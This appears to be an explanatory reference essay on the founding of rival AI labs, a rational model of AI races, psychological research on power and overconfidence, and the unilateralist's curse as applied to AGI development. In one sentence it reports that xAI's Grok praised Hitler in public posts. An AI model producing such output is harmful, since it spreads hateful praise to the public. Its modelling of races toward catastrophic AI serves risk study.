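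These are sensible warnings, but like Altman's remarks about Tolkien's ring, they show only that Amodei recognises the motive. Better evidence comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board approached him about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Reuters reported at the time that he declined both. Someone who badly wanted to be in charge when AGI arrived would have been tempted, but Amodei may simply have judged, correctly, that OpenAI's staff would not follow him.

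Amodei's call for a slowdown is harder to interpret. He made it while Anthropic was ahead, and a leader has more to lose from slowing down alone. But if everyone slows down together, the leader keeps its lead, and Amodei presented coordination as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, believes Amodei is sincere, but complains that all the proposals happen to suit Anthropic and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Two months later Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share offering, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

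### xAI

In a television interview in April 2023, Musk gave his reasons for starting a new lab. He said OpenAI was training its AI to be politically correct, which he considered teaching it to lie, and repeated his claim that Larry Page of Google did not care enough about human survival. He said he would therefore create a "third option". He thought an AI that cares about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out people, because people are an interesting part of it.

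Musk's theory that an AI would protect humans because it finds them interesting is weak, since biologists find mice interesting and still kill them in experiments. He offered little beyond this intuition, whereas Anthropic's founders made a case that critics can examine step by step.

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had registered xAI in Nevada earlier that month. Amodei thinks such a pause would have achieved little then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Musk can't use that defence, since he had called for the pause. He could reply that he wanted everyone to stop and would compete only if they did not. A pause would also have given a new lab time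 to catch up.

Instead of founding xAI, Musk could have given money to Anthropic, which already existed and would have welcomed it, paid for safety research, or campaigned for regulation. He did support some regulation. In August 2024 he backed a Californian bill that would have imposed safety duties on large models, including xAI's. The governor vetoed it, but Musk's support is good evidence that he was willing to accept limits on his own lab. At an event for startups in June 2025, he said that AI was going to happen whether he took part or not, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He was openly saying that he wanted a role in AI, though not necessarily the decisive one.

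xAI released its chatbot, Grok, in November 2023 and built one of the world's largest computing clusters in Memphis, Tennessee. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts, for which the company apologised. Musk had started xAI as a benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider the public good, but it gave up that status in 2024, while he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. In February 2026 it became part of SpaceX, which he controls. He had told his co-founders in 2017 that he feared an AGI dictatorship, yet no board at xAI has ever been in a position to overrule him. In September 2026 he responded favourably to Amodei's proposal to slow down, as Karpf notes.

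### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever did not publicly blame anyone when he left OpenAI in May 2024. He wrote that he was confident it would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" under Altman and his colleagues. Five weeks later he announced Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher. If he had meant what he wrote about OpenAI, there would have been little need for a new lab, so his 2023 memo to OpenAI's board is probably a better guide to what he thought.

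In their announcement, the founders promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They would sell nothing before then, so that no customer or product deadline would rush them. They also planned to advance the technology "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead", but did not explain how they would know it was ahead.

This design addresses the most common criticism of Anthropic, that commerce corrupts a careful lab, but it gives up most of the benefits of Anthropic's approach. A lab that releases no models cannot show rivals a better way to release them, and outsiders have almost nothing to inspect. Safe Superintelligence still depends on investors, who put in about $3 billion in its first year and presumably expect a return eventually.

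Sutskever could have joined Anthropic, whose founders he had worked with, but in 2023 he had opposed merging OpenAI with it. In 2025 Meta approached him about buying his company, and he declined. Gross left for Meta that summer, and Sutskever became chief executive. Refusing Meta is weak evidence that he wanted a decisive role, because he had good reason to doubt Meta would be as careful. Passing over Anthropic is somewhat stronger evidence, though he may have thought his scientific approach was different enough to need its own lab.

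He has since become less sure of the plan. In a November 2025 interview, he said he now saw more value in introducing the world to powerful AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine until they see it. Anthropic could have made a similar argument. Safe Superintelligence had released no product by the end of that year.

### The ring passes on

The three labs belong to a longer chain of labs founded out of distrust. Hassabis wanted one careful team, which made Musk and Altman fear that he would control AGI, so they founded OpenAI. Distrust of OpenAI's leaders then led to Anthropic and, it seems, to Safe Superintelligence, while Musk's distrust of both Google and OpenAI led to xAI. Critics call this pattern the "one ring" memeplex, after the ring that Altman wrote about. A memeplex is a set of ideas that spread together. Here, people who fear that somebody else will hold the power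 come to think they had better hold it themselves, and acting on that thought makes others fear them in turn.

Some critics now fear Anthropic itself. Just before its share offering, the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaigning nonprofit, joined a statement that accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing "to build it first". In its announcement of the statement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the centre also accused Anthropic of trying to "consolidate power". The signers included Nobel and Turing prize winners, but also a well-known advocate of faster AI development who writes as Beff Jezos, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The signers agree on so little else that they probably were not all worried about the same thing. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider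 Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

A new lab adds risk even if it is safer than the existing ones. Suppose four labs each have a 16% chance of taking some disastrous step. The chance that at least one of them does is about 50%. Adding a fifth lab with only a 5% chance raises the overall chance to 53%, because its caution doesn't make the other four safer. If the four respond to the competition by cutting corners, and their chance rises to 17% each, the overall chance reaches 55%. But if they copy the newcomer's methods and their chance falls to just under 15% each, the overall chance returns to about 50%.

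The criticism oversimplifies the pattern a little. A fear can spread from person to person and still be correct each time, and several of these people had specific grounds for it. Not everyone who shares the fear starts a lab, either. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, convinced that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. He wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he was joining METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (Benton, 2026). Adler co-founded an organisation that sets safety standards. Both chose work that could make AI safer without building it themselves.

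### What rivals and governments copied

The best evidence for Anthropic's defence comes from safety policies and regulation. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to its first scaling policy within a few months. Some companies also began to block help with biological weapons by using classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and a model's answers. California, New York and the European Union have since started to require large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

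Anthropic is judging its own influence here, and it was not the only influence. Before a summit on AI safety in November 2023, the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, so some would probably have written one anyway. Still, Anthropic was early, and the later documents resemble its own. Even xAI published a risk policy in 2025. Anthropic's commitment in September 2026 to embedded outside evaluators is a newer example. According to Amodei, a White House accord has since called for similar steps across the industry.

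If other labs copied the policy because Anthropic had shown that a serious company could operate under it, they can copy the removal of the pause just as easily.

Anthropic has also affected research, though this is harder to measure. It has published work on how to look inside models and how to train them with written principles, which researchers at other labs can use. But it also attracts people who might have done similar work elsewhere. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, to help design Claude's character, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). Because the foundation lost him, whether safety research gained overall depends on how much more he can do at Anthropic.

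By the same standard, xAI and Safe Superintelligence have much less to show. Musk has publicly supported some regulation, but no rival appears to have adopted a safety practice because xAI had it first. Sutskever's company has kept its work private, so outsiders can't see any good influence it may have had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, allows that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

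### The world without them

Some of the harm from competition is documented. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried to release ChatGPT in late 2022 after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Anthropic was holding Claude back, partly to avoid speeding up the field, but the company's existence seems to have sped it up anyway. ChatGPT in turn alarmed Google. But OpenAI already had the underlying model, so without Anthropic it might have released the same product a few months later, with much the same result.

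Amodei writes that Anthropic's "track record validates the overall strategy". The record shows that the company has sometimes given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. But his claim depends on what would have happened without the company, which the record can't show. If the seven founders had stayed, OpenAI would have kept the people who led its work on GPT-3. It might have moved faster with them, become more careful because of them, or used a longer lead to take its time. All three are plausible, and no available evidence strongly favours one.

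The main unknown about xAI is how much its spending on computing pushed others to spend more when they were all expanding as fast as they could. Safe Superintelligence has probably changed the race least so far, but if its researchers have made a large discovery, only they and perhaps their investors know. Nobody can say how much later today's AI would have arrived if none of the three labs had existed, or whether it would have been safer.

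## What experiments and a model of racing say about wanting to be the one who wins

Distrust of one lab led people to found the next, and each new lab added a competitor. Two years before OpenAI was founded, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled how such competition would affect safety if every team behaved rationally, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). Their model includes a term for enmity, which is how much a team prefers its own safe win to a rival's. A wish for a decisive role is one source of enmity, because someone who wants to be the one who builds AGI loses something even when a rival builds it safely.

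### The race model

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

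In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model excludes values of e above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

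Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth se, the difference between its own success and a rival's, multiplied by the chance of success. But the team might have won anyway, and those wins are now less safe, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

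se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With two teams and µ = 1, both are completely safe at an enmity of 0.5. At an enmity of 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The two cases differ only in how much the teams mind losing, not in how skilled they are.

A large µ also makes the race safer. Skill then decides most of the outcome, and a team gains little by skimping.

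The most surprising result concerns information. The table gives the chance of disaster at µ = 1, calculated for this reference from the published formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
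| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

When every team's capability is public, the leading team knows the gap, Δ, between itself and the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level more than Δ lower. It gains by doing so as long as s − Δ, its payoff from a risky win, is greater than s(1 − e), its payoff from letting the leader win, where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader therefore lowers its own safety to Δ/e, where the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so it accepts a 60% risk of disaster to protect its lead.

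Adding teams raises the danger in every column of the table. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, which occurs when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. Extra teams can then make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others. The number of teams, *n*, should include only those with a real chance of winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries in 2020, but most of them had no such chance.

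The table is not a good reason for labs to hide their progress. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to keep to a safe pace. The results probably differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so nobody can reward a rival's restraint. Firms that choose repeatedly can hold back for as long as they see the other holding back. Real labs also choose repeatedly, so the newer result is probably the better guide for them.

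### A shortcut for two teams

This reference's own simplified example shows how little selfishness is enough for a race. Two equally capable teams both take every precaution. Each wins half the time, so each expects a payoff of ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − e), or 1 − e/2. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the payoffs in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and its version gives the same expression for two fully safe teams.

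Suppose one team finds a shortcut that raises its chance of winning to 0.9 but lowers the chance that its win is safe to 0.8. Its expected value is then 0.9 × 0.8 from its own wins plus 0.1 × (1 − e) from its rival's, or 0.82 − 0.1e. Without the shortcut it expects 1 − e/2, so it does better by taking the shortcut when e is above 0.45. Such a team may want nothing for itself except to be the winner, yet it accepts an 18% risk of disaster, up from zero.

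If the rival stays safe, it wins only 10% of the time and has an expected payoff of 0.82 − 0.72e. If it takes the same shortcut, the teams are equally likely to win again and its expected payoff is 0.8 − 0.4e. Copying is better once the enmity e exceeds about 0.06, so a team that would never have taken the shortcut first will copy a rival that does, even if it barely minds losing. At an enmity of 0.5, each team's expected payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.6, and the world has a 20% chance of disaster.

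When both teams' enmity is between 0.06 and 0.45, they stay safe if they trust each other to do the same and race if they don't. This is one way Critch's prediction could come true, since a lab that announces a plan to overpower its rivals gives them a reason to distrust it.

If the teams differ in enmity, the one that minds losing more has an advantage. A team with an enmity of 0.6 takes the shortcut, while a rival with an enmity of 0.03 stays safe and loses nine times out of ten. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly warns that superintelligence may come first from people "prepared to throw safety out the window". A person with a strong wish for the role may therefore win a race even if such people are rare among the entrants.

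All of this takes the enmity between teams, e, as given. A team may mind a rival's safe success because it would lose profits, because it dislikes what the rival would do with a working AI, or because it wanted to do the job itself. A windfall clause, under which AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, would reduce enmity over money, but not the enmity of a founder who minds losing the role.

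### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people race each other for money. In each round, players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the risk that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

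The researchers' main preregistered predictions failed. People facing a 90% maximum risk chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate test of each person's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. If a player's rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the odds that the player would do so were about 1.8 times as high. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step the leader was ahead lowered the leader's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, though this result was only just statistically significant and disappeared in one version of the analysis. A lead did not seem to lower the odds for players who had just chosen Unsafe.

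These patterns came from a search made after the planned tests failed, so a new experiment needs to confirm them. The response to a rival's Unsafe move does fit the two-team example, where one side's shortcut makes the other far more willing to take one. But the game did not test a wish to be decisive, because players had an ordinary financial reason to want to be ahead. A reckless player also risked only their own winnings, whereas a reckless AI lab puts everyone at risk.

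### Power, control and overconfidence

Psychologists have more direct evidence of how a sense of power affects judgment. In an experiment by Nathanael Fast and colleagues, described in Rigoglioso (2008), some people wrote about a time when they had power over others, and others wrote about a time when they lacked it. All the participants then predicted the result of a die roll and chose whether to roll the die themselves or let another person do it. Everyone who had written about having power chose to roll it themselves, compared with 58% of the others.

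The experiment is close to a small-scale test of whether someone would accept the same result from another person. A die is equally random whoever throws it, so a preference for throwing it can rest on a belief about who is more competent only if that belief is an illusion. Even in the group without power, more than half wanted to throw it themselves. But participants gave up nothing by insisting on throwing the die or by letting someone else do it, so the experiment does not show how much people would give up for the role.

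In a related experiment, researchers gave people the role of manager or subordinate. The managers thought they would have more control over an organisation's fate than the subordinates did, although both groups had only read about the organisation and their roles had nothing to do with it.

The later paper *Power and overconfident decision-making* (Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues, 2012) reports five experiments. Three used the same writing exercise, one measured the power people had at work, and one assigned people to powerful or powerless roles. According to a university release, *Does power cloud one's ability to make good decisions?* (2012), participants in one experiment answered six factual questions and bet money on how accurate they had been. Those who felt powerful lost money, while those who did not feel powerful bet more cautiously and broke even or better.

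In the experiment with assigned roles, the researchers also gave people false scores for leadership ability. People in powerful roles lost more money than people in powerless ones, except when a low score had made the powerful doubt their competence. The effect seems to depend on feeling powerful, not just on holding the position. Fast advised leaders to surround themselves with people who would challenge them, though a leader who feels certain will see less need for such people.

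It is unclear how far to trust these results, because several well-known findings from similar research have not held up. One earlier study reported that people who were made to feel powerful became better at golf and darts. *Direct and conceptual replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* retested this and concluded that power may have little or no effect on such skills. This does not refute the betting results, since it concerns physical performance, but it is a reason to be wary of effects produced by a few minutes of thinking about power.

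*Low power individuals in social power research* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 399 studies and found a different problem. In 64% of them, researchers compared powerful people only with powerless ones, with no neutral group. Such a study cannot show whether power made one group bolder or powerlessness made the other more timid. Researchers in more than half of these studies still attributed the difference to power. The gap between 100% and 58% in the die experiment, as Rigoglioso reports it, is open to the same doubt.

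*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a much larger and more encouraging review, pooled 813 samples with 269,534 participants. It tested a theory that power turns people's attention to rewards and makes them act more freely, while a lack of power makes them watch for threats and hold back. The data supported the theory, and power's links to boldness were stronger than its links to caution. Power appeared to affect behavior mostly through emotion. Tyler Sabey, who led the review, compares power to caffeine in the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), saying that it strengthens tendencies a person already has. He links power to risky decisions and aggression, but also to helping others.

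### Wanting status and wanting to matter

In nearly all of this research, people become more confident after they get power. A founder who longs for the deciding role often does not have it yet, so the more relevant question is whether wanting the role distorts judgment before someone has it.

The closest evidence concerns the desire for status. In 2012, Cameron Anderson and colleagues reported that people who wanted status more were more overconfident about how well they had done on a task relative to other people. FORRT's *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, a page in a catalogue of replications, records that Mayiwar and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2026. With the original questionnaire, a person one standard deviation higher in desire for status was about 0.19 standard deviations higher in overconfidence; with a different questionnaire, the figure was 0.31.

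These effects are modest and would leave most differences in overconfidence unexplained. But founders of AI labs are probably more ambitious than average. If the relationship is linear, someone two standard deviations above the mean in desire for status would be 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations more overconfident than average. That is close to the bias of 0.5 in the earlier illustration of the unilateralist's curse, although misjudging a test score is very different from misjudging a risk of extinction. The study also can't show that the desire for status causes the overconfidence.

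Wanting status is also not quite the same as wanting a decisive role, since a person may want to have changed history without anyone knowing. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski's theory of a "quest for significance" comes closer. He argues that people need to feel that they matter, and that this need becomes urgent after a humiliation or when they see a chance of greatness. Whether they pursue it through charity, science or violence then depends on the ideas and people around them. Szilard's plan to save mankind fits this description well, but so does almost any ambitious life. Researchers have also tested the theory mostly on violent extremists, who are a poor comparison for people running companies.

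### Chief executives who think highly of themselves

Research on company leaders avoids the brevity of laboratory exercises. In *It's all about me* (2007), Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick studied 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. Because Chatterjee and Hambrick did not expect executives to answer a narcissism questionnaire honestly, they used four indirect measures: how prominent each chief executive's photograph was in the annual report, how prominently the executive featured in press releases, how often the executive said "I" and "me" in interviews, and how much more the executive earned than the company's next-highest-paid executive.

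More narcissistic executives changed strategy more often and made more and larger acquisitions, according to a university release, *New study measures narcissistic CEOs' effect on corporate strategy, performance* (2007). Their companies also had more extreme swings in performance. But the researchers found no sign that narcissism led to "systematically better or worse performance", as quoted by AMA, an American management association.

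That is almost reassuring for investors who own shares in many firms, because the good and bad years cancel out, but with AGI they might not. If one very bad result is permanent, a leader whose bets are sound on average but unusually large is more dangerous than one who makes smaller bets with the same average result.

These measures of narcissism are indirect. A large photograph may reflect the publicity department's taste, and a high salary may reflect a weak board. Seventeen years later, Junge et al. were still working on how to measure the trait in executives (*Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface*, 2024).

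### From students and software firms to AI founders

Chatterjee and Hambrick's sample is the most similar to today's AI founders because it came from the computer industry, but those executives mostly ran established businesses whose worst failure was bankruptcy. The betting experiments are less similar to the founders' situation. Writing about power for a few minutes before answering trivia questions is different from holding power for years, and participants can soon check a trivia guess against the right answer. Nobody can check an estimate of the danger from AGI that way until it is too late, so a founder's overconfidence could last longer and grow larger.

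Some of a founder's confidence is justified, though. People who have built a leading lab have more control over events than most, and they have often succeeded where others predicted failure. A belief in one's own control that would be an illusion in a student may be roughly correct in Hassabis or Amodei. But success at building AI is only weak evidence of good judgment about whether to build it.

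The research suggests that power and a desire for status both tend to go with overconfidence. It cannot show that any particular founder has misjudged the risk, because even a reliable average effect can have many exceptions.

### Explanations that need no such wish

Much of the racing could happen without anybody wanting to be the one who wins. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* explains racing with rewards and a danger that all the labs share. It separates a lab's impatience for those rewards, the part of the danger that falls on others, and the contest with rivals. None of these requires a founder to care about a place in history. If profit is the main motive, racing should slow when companies agree to share the winnings.

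Governments also fear what a hostile state could do with AGI. That fear explains why American officials might help American labs, but much less about why Americans founded new labs to compete with other American labs. A founder worried mainly about China would mind losing to a Chinese company but would be fairly relaxed about losing to a Californian one, and might propose merging with it.

Sincere disagreement about risk is the hardest explanation to distinguish from the wish to be the one who wins. In the two-team example, a team with an enmity of 0.45 is exactly at the threshold for taking the shortcut. So is a team with no enmity that believes its rival's "safe" AI has only a 55% chance of being safe. Both teams expect to lose 0.45 if the rival wins, so they will make the same decisions.

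Evidence about the rival could show whether a team is racing because it worries about the rival's safety or because it wants the decisive role itself. If outside evaluators whom both labs trust found the rival's precautions as good as the team's own, a worried team should be willing to slow down, while a team that wanted the role would have as much reason to race as before.

James O'Sullivan, who lectures on culture and technology at University College Cork, gives a more cynical explanation in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He argues that talk of inevitable superintelligence is itself a way of winning power. The companies make themselves seem indispensable by warning of catastrophe, and they make a choice look inevitable by saying that AGI is coming anyway. A forecast of five to 20 years is near enough to attract enormous investment while still putting off accountability. He thinks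 Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 showed that the real interest was profit.

O'Sullivan is right that the warnings benefit those who give them, and people outside the labs should ask who gains when a founder says that AGI can't be stopped. But people can sincerely hold a belief that benefits them. Yudkowsky and his colleagues warned about superintelligence for years when doing so brought them little money or influence. O'Sullivan also treats AGI as something whose predicted date will always be pushed back, which is a much weaker argument in late 2026 than it used to be.

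Some of the measures he complains about also weaken his claim that the talk helps companies avoid regulation. He objects that an American executive order, a British taskforce and part of the European Union's AI Act concentrated on extreme future risks, but several of these measures placed their heaviest duties on the companies building the most capable models. He could reply that such rules are easier for a rich lab to bear than limits on how it treats workers or uses data today. If the talk is mainly a strategy, we would expect founders to stress the danger most when they need money or favourable laws, and to lose interest when the proposed remedy would bind their own company. Musk's support for the Californian bill in 2024 counts against this prediction in at least one case.

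Fernández Domingos and Han's game would measure enmity more directly if it paid both players the same amount whenever either one finished safely, and nothing if the winner's project failed. Players would then have no financial reason to care who won. Anyone who still chose Unsafe to get ahead would be giving up money to be first, and the amount would be an estimate of e. The experiment would be more informative if some of the players had tried to start companies.

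Documents are probably the best available evidence about the founders themselves. Psychologists already score speeches and letters for signs of a desire for power. *Implicit motives and conflict intensity* (2026) pooled 24 studies comparing documents from more and less intense conflicts, and it describes the link between such language and more intense conflict as well supported. Researchers could score the founders' emails the same way, without telling the scorers who wrote them, but they would need fuller archives than the selection now public.

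## Whether someone able to act alone should defer to others

An overconfident person does less damage if other people's judgment also counts. This is the idea behind the principle of conformity, which Bostrom and colleagues propose as the remedy for the unilateralist's curse. It is meant for people acting for the common good who could take or block a step whatever others think. They should reduce their likelihood of "unilaterally undertaking or spoiling the initiative" by enough that, if everyone in that position did the same, the group would no longer act too often or too rarely.

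### Sharing, correcting and deferring

The most obvious way to comply is to share information. Five people who pool their estimates will usually get closer to the truth than any one of them. But the people able to act may not know of each other, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous step, as it was with the hydrogen bomb's mechanism. People who know the same facts also often still disagree. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions, but real people start from different assumptions.

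A person can also correct their estimate of an action's value without talking to anyone. Bidders who understand the winner's curse ask what an item would be worth if their bid turned out to be the highest, and they bid less as a result. Someone thinking of acting alone can similarly reason that their decision matters only if everyone else holds back, and that if everyone else does, their own estimate was probably too high.

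Bostrom and colleagues calculated how large this correction should be. They assumed that the true values of possible steps and each person's errors in estimating them follow normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They also assumed that the errors are independent, and that everyone knows all this and acts only on estimates above the same bar. One person alone should act on any estimate above 0. The best bar is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. With a bar of 1, at least one of four people takes a step worth −1 about 9% of the time, compared with 50% if each acts on any positive estimate. But all four miss a step worth +1 about 6% of the time, which would almost never happen with a bar of 0.

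The correction works only if most people make it. If one person in a group of five raises their threshold for acting and the other four don't, the chance that someone takes the harmful step falls only from 58% to 51%.

The remaining way to comply is for people to keep their own opinions but let the group, or one member of it, decide. Bostrom and colleagues show that even an absurd rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, helps because height is unrelated to optimism. A majority vote works better still, because the result follows the person with the middle estimate, so one wild overestimate doesn't change it.

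The table compares these methods for five people, using figures calculated for this reference from the same assumptions. A group that always knew the true value would have an average payoff of 0.40.

| How the five decide | Take a step worth −1 | Miss a step worth +1 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on any positive estimate | 58% | 0.01% | 0.21 |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 16% | 0.28 |
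| Each raises the bar to about 1.1 | 8% | 5% | 0.33 |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% | 0.35 |
| They pool their estimates | 1% | 1% | 0.36 |

A vote also protects best against a member who wants the decisive role. In the earlier example, where one person in five had a bias of 1, the chance that somebody took the harmful step was 75%. If the same five people vote, it is about 7%. Sharing facts would not change the biased member's wish, and nobody could check whether that member had honestly raised their threshold for acting.

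Scientists have deferred to each other in this way at least once. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They kept to this until attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. Szilard had wanted physicists to do something similar in 1939. But the microbiologists gave up less than a year of work, and no company's survival depended on that work.

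### Mavericks, Ellsberg and the mafia

Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle might have done harm if people had always followed it, because much progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. In the 2013 version of their paper, they admit that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and call this "embarrassing for our argumentation".

"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers three possible reasons why acting alone seems to have worked well in the past. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who did harm. Past societies may have demanded so much obedience that the curse's push toward acting alone was a useful correction. Or humanity may have been lucky, having in effect made one large bet on science that happened to succeed.

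These explanations lead to different advice. If it was luck, people should adopt the principle now. If the curse was offsetting too much obedience, and that obedience persists, adopting the principle could make things worse by removing the offset. Bostrom and colleagues think science has changed since Galileo, because researchers now win prizes for being original and first.

The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that the pressure to conform is still strong. People who dissent can lose funding, promotion or freedom, and finding a better way of doing anything is already hard. The post's heroes include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery; Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands; and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning false.

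These are weak counterexamples. Schindler and Tubman defied people who were not seeking the common good, so the model does not apply to them. Any hospital could have dropped Semmelweis's handwashing if it had failed, and Petrov is famous for holding back. The post accepts that weapons technology needs particular caution, but says that altruists acting alone are "at most a minor factor" there. Theodore Hall's espionage is hard to call minor. The post's point about pressure is stronger, but it hardly fits the founders of AI labs, who received billions of dollars from investors for going ahead.

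Deference can also weaken the independent thinking that makes a group's judgment valuable. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) models groups whose members want each other's approval. Such a group can settle into a culture where people routinely ask for reasons and test alternatives, or into one where hardly anyone does. A commenter on the forum post recommended "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally" and pointed out that if most people take their opinion from one guru, their agreement is worth little more than the guru's opinion.

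Daniel Ellsberg is a harder case. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the others with access presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

Bostrom and colleagues answer that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have approved. Ellsberg could not show outsiders the papers without leaking them, but he could have imagined how they would vote after reading them. Another commenter replied that the insiders were poor judges of the common good because many had taken part in what the papers revealed. Both replies help Ellsberg, but they make the principle easier to abuse, since Hall could have imagined that most of the world would want the Soviet Union to have the bomb too.

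The 2013 version also raises the objection that the principle could strengthen already powerful groups. If each boss in a mafia cartel can destroy it by walking out, everyone else is safer when the bosses do not defer to each other. American competition law restricts cooperation between companies for a similar reason. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts ordinarily condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without considering its justification. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that competing on price would endanger public safety. Felstead favours a narrow exception for AI safety, with conditions to stop labs from using it as cover for collusion.

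So when labs defer to each other, they are not necessarily deferring to the people their decisions affect.

### Where the curse matters most

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the model of an AI race, accepts the argument but thinks society usually copes with the curse. He writes that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch them. He also thinks an entrepreneur should often try an idea that most people consider worthless, since the market will reject it if they are right.

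Armstrong thinks the unilateralist's curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, where there are no checks like drug trials. He says future AI fits all three descriptions, though he excluded the AI of 2016. Several governments have since begun to require labs to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but publishing a plan is a much weaker check than a drug trial. By his criteria, anyone building AGI now has a strong reason to defer.

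### When one lab can spoil a pause

In Norse mythology, the goddess Hel agreed to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed there. When a plan needs everyone's agreement, the unilateralist's curse works in reverse, because one person's mistaken refusal can block a good plan. The principle of conformity then requires people to be less ready to refuse.

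If a pause in AI development works only when every leading lab takes part, any one of them can block it. Suppose five labs consider a pause whose true value is +1, and their estimates of that value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that at least one lab thinks the pause harmful and refuses is 58%. If each lab refuses only when its estimate is below about −1.1, the chance falls to 8%.

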